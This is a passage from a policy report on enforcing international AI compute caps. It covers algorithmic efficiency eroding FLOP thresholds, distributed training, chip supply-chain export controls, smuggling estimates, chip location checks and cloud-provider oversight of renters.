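At the central estimate, a rule that covers owners of 3,200 chips today would have to cover owners of three chips in three years to limit the same ability. Even the loosest treaty limit, 10^27 FLOP, would soon go out of date. Reaching that limit in 90 days takes about 320,000 H100s today. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, 10,000 H100s could reach the same ability in the same time after 18 months, and a site of that size is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably find. If efficiency doubles each year, this would take five years.

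Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to reach this point first. Inspectors can still watch each chip in a known data centre however low the limit falls.

### Why the estimates differ so much

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates an efficiency gain of about 6 times a year, or about 9 when it considers only the most efficient models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only about 1.6 when data and model size stay the same.

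Part of the trouble is that there is little data, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI gives an example of the absurd estimates this can produce. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

The estimates also mix different kinds of progress. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute. If a treaty did the same, a party could use a powerful model trained before the agreement to train successors with less compute than the limit.

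Other gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from developers using a few good ideas at ever larger scales, rather than from a steady supply of new ones.

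If so, a cap on training would slow the gains that undermine it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which abilities stagnate once training compute stops growing. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the improvements in the *Origin* results that work equally well at any scale add up to only about 9% a year. At that rate, the table's figure of 3,200 chips would fall only to about 2,500 after three years.

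This is the best reason to think that a threshold might last, but the evidence for it is weak. The *Origin* experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the results for modern models are extrapolations to 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A treaty that relied on a gain of 9% would fail badly if the true gain were anywhere near tenfold.

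A limit can weaken even if algorithms don't improve, because the parties may keep accumulating chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, with compute doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to respond. Deterring a breach therefore requires more monitoring as the pause continues, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come after almost 32 months. The exact dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, but the mechanism is plausible and is a reason to limit new chips as well as training runs.

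### Compute used after the main training run

A limit on the main training run leaves out two later uses of compute, the first of which is post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Early reasoning models, which were post-trained to work through a problem before answering, reached the same scores on some science and mathematics tests with roughly a tenth of the compute.

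Rules can cover post-training by counting its compute toward the total for the model, as the American control on weights did, or by giving it a separate limit, as Scher and colleagues propose. But developers report little about how much compute they use for post-training, so drafters have little data for setting a limit.

The second is inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can improve a system's answers by using more compute when it runs, and Daley warns that this can add abilities without new training. Suppose a model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each word or part of a word it produces, and produces ten million of them on one hard problem. The total is 2 × 10^18 FLOP, one five-millionth of a 10^25 FLOP limit. Banning inference above some total would require the parties to decide which tasks, users and months to add together.

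Such a limit would go out of date too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, or about 27 over three years. But Barnett argues that if dangerous abilities require a very large amount of inference, only big clusters could supply it, and the parties would already be monitoring those.

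### One run, many sites

A developer can also split a training run among sites that are each too small to attract attention. The sites have to exchange updates to the model over ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the cables inside a data centre, but newer methods let them do so less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that sites with about 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. In work that Barnett cites, a group trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet in 2026, using computers whose owners didn't have to trust one another. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter for each piece of text, training a model of that size on a trillion pieces takes about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half of the strictest treaty limit.

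Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters of 16 H100s or more. Breaking their limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes about 320 chips, so 22 unmonitored clusters of 15 chips could do it together. If slow connections between the clusters halved utilisation from 40% to 20%, 43 clusters would be needed. After a year of tenfold efficiency gains, three clusters at 40% utilisation could produce an equally capable model.

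The parties could lower the size at which monitoring begins, but they would then have to inspect many more owners. Barnett also suggests limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary could disguise it. The American rule of November 2026 counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, but an inspector still has to discover the link. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for buildings.

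### Changing the limit without an authority

Somebody has to lower an outdated limit. Within a country, a legislature or agency can do it. Rival states could agree on a schedule in advance, meet for periodic reviews, or give the decision to a council.

A limit that falls on an automatic schedule needs no further consent, but it can fall at the wrong rate. Suppose a treaty divides its limit by three every year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, then after three years the limit has fallen by a factor of 27 when it should have fallen by 1,000, so it is about 37 times too high. If efficiency only doubles each year, the limit after three years is more than three times too low and forbids work the drafters meant to allow. Developers who know when the next reduction is due can also rush their largest runs through before it.

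Periodic reviews let the parties use new evidence, but the old limit stays in force until they agree on another, so a party that benefits from it can keep it by continuing to argue. Daley expects disputes over when an efficiency gain makes a threshold obsolete, and finds a precedent in the nuclear test ban talks. Both sides there had a technical case on whether a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the tremor. Opponents of a ban emphasised the assumptions under which this would work best, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to do.

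The developers whom the limit would restrict also hold the best evidence on efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed to reach a given ability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61. If a state's laboratory discovered a way to train with much less compute, the state could keep it secret, oppose a lower limit and train a far more capable model without breaking the rule.

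Scher and colleagues' draft agreement uses a council of the parties, which can act between scheduled reviews. But if every member must agree, one can block a change, and if a majority is enough, the losing side can ignore the result. The Montreal Protocol does let a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds the members that voted against it. A great power is unlikely to accept this for a technology it considers vital to its security. It would also have reason to suspect the motives behind a vote, because a state that has already trained a powerful model loses little when the limit falls, while its rivals lose the chance to catch up.

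The default when the parties disagree may therefore matter more than where they meet. If the limit stays the same until a council lowers it, stalling weakens the rule every month. A limit that falls on schedule until the council agrees to pause it would instead get stricter during a stalemate. This gives everyone a reason to negotiate, but it also makes leaving the agreement more attractive if the schedule proves too harsh.

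### Limiting research and publication

The parties could instead try to slow the efficiency gains. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. The restrictions would ideally cover only work that increases general AI abilities or makes distributed training easier. Governments might keep track of the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if several of the best disappeared into a secret programme.

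Tadepalli's model provides another argument for targeting efficiency. It holds chips and human staff constant, roughly as a strict cap on hardware would. Under those conditions, AI systems could still speed up AI research indefinitely if they took over research tasks quickly enough and if each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubled efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is that a doubling of effort multiplies efficiency by 2.1, so reducing these returns by about 6% would prevent the indefinite speed-up. But the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 5.7, and the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Regulators also have no way to reduce the returns to research by 6%.

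Restrictions on efficiency research would be hard to enforce because the experiments can be small. The largest experiments in the *Origin* study used 10^18 FLOP each, which would take a single H100 about 42 minutes. Researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state that won't open its military data centres to inspectors is unlikely to open its classified research. If AI systems do the research, interviewing people would reveal little. But a cap on large training runs might slow efficiency research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, and developers could no longer test them at that scale.

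Restrictions on publication are easier to enforce than restrictions on research, but they have mixed effects. In Gan's example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader, so secrecy would slow the follower considerably. That share comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is already proprietary, so a publication ban would have less left to stop. Secrecy would also deprive the parties of the papers that show when a threshold is out of date.

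Defenders of free inquiry object that efficient training methods are general knowledge. These methods also make medical and scientific models cheaper, and small laboratories need them most. A ban would require officials to judge research by what others might do with it, and would give them power over work that embarrasses a government or threatens a favoured company. American courts have also been wary of restraints on publication. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export rules on publishing encryption code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

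Supporters of restrictions can reply that societies already accept secrecy for weapon designs. The comparison is strongest for a narrow result with an obvious dangerous use, and much weaker for a better way to filter training data, which almost every developer could use harmlessly.

### Compute as a warning sign

Daley accepts that compute is not a permanent measure of ability, but still considers it a useful warning sign. A large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. An outdated threshold is less serious under a rule that only requires states to declare such runs than under a ban, because a declaration is treated as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof of danger.

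The evidence supports this view for the most advanced models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most progress at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithmic improvements. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of as much as 8,000. Large runs are therefore a good place to look for abilities that no model has had before, but their absence is poor evidence that nobody is reproducing an existing ability. Even a leading model can use less training compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did.

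These two purposes require a threshold to move in opposite directions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to about 1.25 × 10^27 in three years to keep singling out the runs most likely to produce something new. To keep covering the abilities that 10^25 FLOP can produce today, it would have to fall to 10^22 over the same period, by Epoch AI's central estimate. An agreement could use the higher threshold for declarations and inspections of new models. Applying the lower one would require some way to control what people do with a handful of chips, which compute monitoring cannot provide.

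## Chip makers as the point where access can be refused

Suppliers can act before anyone has chips to monitor, because almost every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies, each of which can refuse to sell. This is one of the few penalties that work without the violator's consent.

### From lithography machine to server

An AI chip begins as a silicon wafer, on which a machine prints circuit patterns with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print with it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses them to make logic chips, which do the calculations, from designs by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC then packages these chips with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the logic chips running. Companies such as Super Micro and Dell build the finished chips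 into servers.

Most of the shares below come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The figure for logic chips comes from Epoch AI's work on supply constraints.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Governments with direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | All | Netherlands |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the supply between them | South Korea, United States |
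| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly all of the type that leading AI chips use | Taiwan |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Nvidia: about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025, and two-thirds of their computing power | United States, China |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell, Asus and others | Spread among many firms | Several |

Memory is the most expensive component of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025.

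A buyer can try another server maker if one refuses to sell, but no other company can supply the machines that ASML refuses to sell to a chip factory. Refusing machines takes longer to have an effect, though, because a factory needs years to install them and reach full production.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration would let the parties to an agreement track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, at worst, halt production. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. The engineering argument is convincing, but China already has its own chip factories, so a complete halt would need Beijing's consent.

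### Refusal as a penalty

If the Dutch government withholds an export licence, ASML cannot legally ship the machine, and Dutch courts can punish it if it does. The Netherlands can therefore keep the machine from a foreign buyer whose government never agreed to the restriction, using a law that binds only a Dutch company.

The repeated game described earlier shows how much this could add to deterrence. A cheat that the other side catches drops from 3 points a month to 1. Suppose suppliers also cut it off, at a cost of another x points a month. Restraint then pays when:

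p ≥ (1 − δ)(t − c)/(δ(c − d + x))

If x is 2, the minimum monthly chance of detection required falls from 5.3% to 2.6%. If the cheat can replace half of what it has lost, x is 1 and the minimum is 3.5%. If it can replace all of it, the minimum is 5.3%, the same as without the refusal.

A refusal also leaves the buyer with the chips it already has. Epoch AI found that developers were still publishing frontier models trained on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release. A refusal mainly shrinks the buyer's share of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year and China received nothing more, its share would fall to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. That decline would worry a government that expects a long rivalry, but it would not stop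 one that wanted to complete a single forbidden run on existing chips.

The threat is also weaker against the United States than against China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. If the United States broke a compute cap, Taiwan, which relies on American weapons for its defence, would have to cut off Nvidia. China has more leverage through rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. It announced sweeping export controls on rare earths in October 2025 and suspended them after Trump and Xi agreed a truce.

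### Supplier clubs

One government's refusal to allow an export achieves little if another country sells the same product. Since 1949, governments have formed several groups to coordinate export controls, none of which could force its members to comply.

| Club | Members | Who decided on a sale | What other members could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–94 | 17 at the end: the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia | All members, for exceptions to the embargo on communist states | Veto it |
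| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since the mid-1970s | 48, including the United States, Russia and China | The seller's government, under guidelines adopted by consensus | Object |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42, including the United States and Russia but not China | The seller's government, using control lists adopted by consensus | Compare notes on refusals and some approvals |

CoCom was the strictest export-control club, but it had no treaty and could not punish violators. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and Japan tightened its export law. The US Congress, acting outside CoCom, did far more damage by cutting off access to a large customer. It barred Toshiba Machine and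 Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years.

American pressure had limits even during the Cold War. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, backed their companies, and the administration lifted the sanctions within five months.

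The Nuclear Suppliers Group has mostly tolerated sales that its members disliked. Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001, although nearly all the members that discussed the sale thought it broke the guidelines. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement it made before joining the group covered them. Neither country lost its membership. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from a central rule.

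The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves even more to each member. Russia can block additions to the arrangement's control lists, so after the invasion of Ukraine other members increasingly adopted new controls through national law.

### Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese controls

Controls on chipmaking also depend on a patchwork of national laws. The Netherlands has withheld a licence for sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023, after talks with Washington, the Dutch and Japanese governments also restricted exports of some less advanced equipment. Taiwan belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it put Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC on its own control list in 2025. The main barrier to Chinese purchases of advanced South Korean memory is an American rule of December 2024 that covers foreign products made with American technology.

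That reach gives Washington something close to CoCom's veto, but not all allies agreed to it. The proposed MATCH Act would extend the approach. Eastland explains in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that American officials would first negotiate with key allies and then impose controls on their companies directly. An earlier draft would have banned firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the latest version would require American permission. Refusing service can hurt sooner than refusing a sale, because it affects machines a factory is already using.

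Alignment will probably be hardest where sales are largest. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Nvidia's licensed Chinese sales made up about 2% of its revenue in the quarter to October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Washington is therefore asking the Netherlands to accept a proportionally larger loss than the leading American chip company would bear. The pipeline dispute suggests that allies may resist if they also doubt the purpose. A rule they had helped write, such as a compute cap they had joined, would be easier to defend at home.

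### Chips that reached China anyway

One measure of how well refusal works is diversion, the movement of controlled chips to places the rules do not allow. The estimate cited earlier of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines two methods. One adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, discounts doubtful cases and allows for undiscovered ones. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sells. Epoch AI compares its result with an estimate from a ChinaTalk analyst and with an earlier estimate, for 2024 alone, described in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

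| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
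| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. The largest unknown is how much diversion stays hidden. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all diverted chips. If 150,000 of the allegedly diverted chips really reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a 10% detection rate and about 190,000 at 80%.

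Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged chips. In one, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026 over servers worth about $2.5 billion. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China, though they appear to believe that at least half of the total did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Without its supposedly missing chips, the alleged total would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. By contrast, the case of a smaller company, Hao Global, involved 1,776 H100s and ended in a plea deal.

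Public records reveal only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, documented 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low.

Even 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 3% of the world's total, but perhaps a third of China's. The controls have also raised prices, so they work partly like a tax. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled hardware resells for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

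That premium is large compared with the fines. A legal briefing on Mondaq (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If one violation in four led to a fine of twice its value, the average fine would equal half the value of the goods, which is no more than the low end of the premium. Prison sentences of up to 20 years add to the deterrent, but prosecutors must first build a criminal case, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, has had few people to help them. CNAS (2025) found that BIS's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms while its duties grew.

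Politics can slow enforcement too. BIS agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the government transferred the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after contact from Nvidia's lawyers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites the New York Times for that account. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can sell them.

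### Licensed chips that stayed in Hong Kong

The United States has also tried allowing more sales. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips and began judging applications case by case. According to Mondaq (2026), the computing power sold to China and Macau must stay below half of what American customers receive, an independent laboratory must test the chips, and the seller must vet the buyer's remote users. The US Treasury also receives revenue from a separate 25% tariff. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

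Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Sales then began slowly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October, though Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure includes products other than the H200. In November, some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and did not explain why.

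An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s, almost as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. Chinese companies wanted more computing power, but their government preferred to reduce dependence on American technology. A supplier gains little leverage by threatening to withhold a product that the buyer's government is already blocking.

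### Chinese production

Beijing is giving up a lot of compute for this policy. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's latest chips, so together they amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 23 million for Nvidia. The H200s in Hong Kong would have added compute equal to two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year.

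Refusals further up the supply chain explain much of the gap. Without EUV machines, SMIC's best process in mass production fits only half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. Memory is an even tighter constraint:

| Memory in Huawei's 2026 chips | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
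| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Before the American controls of December 2024 took effect, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile this year. A buyer that sees a refusal coming can stockpile to delay its effects by a year or two, which is a problem for any agreement that gives violators a long warning.

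If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output might reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still below Nvidia's output this year.

These comparisons matter for a race, but a compute cap sets an absolute limit. At 40% utilisation, Huawei's 2026 chips could support 275 simultaneous training runs that each reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or almost three that reach 10^27. Even the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, each about half as fast as an H100, could support 37 of the smaller runs. Real performance would be lower because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could not complete a training run on Huawei chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But the software problem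 is temporary, and refusing access to chips can no longer keep China below any of the proposed treaty limits.

Whether the controls sped up this substitution is disputed. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chip development has accelerated as American controls have tightened. After Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Having more customers also gives Huawei more of the feedback it needs to improve its software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar argument when lobbying for the H200 licences.

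However, China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before the 2022 controls. Beijing also restricted imports of the H200 once Washington allowed them, which suggests that selling China more chips does not end its effort to make its own. Refusing to sell finished chips gives Huawei customers, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many it can serve.

### Checking where a chip is

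A supplier that wants to refuse one buyer also needs to know whether chips sold to others have moved. Inspectors can visit and count them, or the chip can answer a signal. In the second method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, the chip can be no further away than:

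distance in kilometres = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China. Network equipment can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away than it is, but it cannot make the chip seem closer, provided the key has stayed in the chip. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so one extra millisecond of delay would make the result inconclusive.

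Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence, which data centre operators install on their servers to report each chip's identity, condition and estimated location. It cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling while operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

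Public evidence on the software consists of deployment figures, not test results. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, about 1% of the number Epoch AI estimates the company will have sold in 2025 and 2026 combined. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that this figure does not show how well the software detects diversion. A useful trial would move some chips without telling the monitors, then report how many moves they noticed and how often they raised a false alarm about chips that had not moved. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, daily checks on 100,000 chips would produce about 100 false alarms a day. A correct location also does not show who is using the chip over a network.

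### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be a signal-based check, a company's own attestation or an inspection. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the bill as light regulation because it does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, when inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The objection is sound, though the Commerce Department could fix this in the detailed rules.

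The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own location software less than three weeks later makes his account more plausible.

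Two related bills would tighten limits on access. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The committee had approved an earlier version 42–2 in January over the objections of David Sacks, then a White House adviser, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A fourth bill, which the Senate passed in May, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

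On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and MATCH acts to the annual defence bill. None is law yet. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, though Eastland notes that it has done so every year for half a century.

### Penalty or permanent barrier

Chip makers have a financial reason to resist refusing sales. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the United States restricted them in 2025. Later that year, Nvidia led a successful campaign against a bill that would have given American customers priority for AI chips. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million on lobbying. A government that collects a 25% tariff on chips bound for China also has a financial reason to allow the sales to continue.

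American chip controls do not reward restraint. Threatening to withhold chips deters a country only if it expects to get them when it complies. China cannot buy Blackwell chips whether or not it limits its training runs, so the ban gives it no reason to accept a compute cap. It does give China a reason to build substitutes, which will make future refusals less effective. Supporters can reply that the ban was meant to slow China's military and AI development, and it has probably helped to do so, but that goal serves an American advantage rather than a rule binding both countries.

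To use refusal as a penalty for breaking a compute agreement, the United States would have to promise export licences while China complied and withdraw them after a proven breach. Suppliers would then lose sales only after a breach, and allies would have a shared rule to enforce. But China would have to believe the promise. The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that the House committee approved would let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution, so a president could offer China chips in return for restraint and then be unable to deliver them.

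## Cloud providers as checkers of their customers

A company that cannot buy advanced chips can often rent them. Export controls traditionally apply to hardware, which a renter does not receive. Companies in Southeast Asia could legally buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to Chinese developers, as Paul Triolo explained to Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*.

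The think tank IFP forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The forecast predates an American rule of November 2026 that makes cloud providers and their suppliers responsible for checking who uses the chips. A provider is well placed to do this because it deals with the customer directly and can cut off access within minutes.

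### What a provider can see

A provider has to bill its customers, assign chips to them and keep its network running. This gives it a lot of information without any inspection of their work:

| Question | What the provider's records show | What they leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Company name, registration and payment account | Who ultimately owns it, and whether it is acting for someone else |
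| How much compute did it have? | Number and type of chips, and hours of use | How hard the chips were working |
| Did the chips work together? | Traffic between them, and whether the customer ordered fast connections | Whether they trained one model or several |
| What were they doing? | The timing of network traffic and power use | The code, the data and the resulting model |

A customer that rents 4,000 H100s with fast connections for three months is probably training a model. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. A customer whose external network traffic rises in the morning and falls at night is more likely to be running a chatbot. But a provider that wants proof has to look at the customer's files or rerun some of the work, and many customers pay for machines that the provider's staff cannot log in to. Nvidia sells confidential computing partly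 to stop providers from seeing their customers' data.

### A few large providers and many small ones

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 63% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to the analyst firm Synergy Research Group. That figure covers all cloud services, not just AI. In the Epoch AI totals given earlier, named owners hold 78% of AI chips, but many of those chips run the owners' own products and are not for rent.

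Checks by a handful of companies would therefore cover much of the market, but possibly not the part that Chinese customers use most. *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*, in The Business Times, reports that American companies account for only about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts of electricity that data centres in Malaysia have contracted for. It is less clear who will use the rest. The article also cites an estimate that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have 7 to 9% of the world's working data centre capacity.

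### The rule of November 2026

The American rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments on it.

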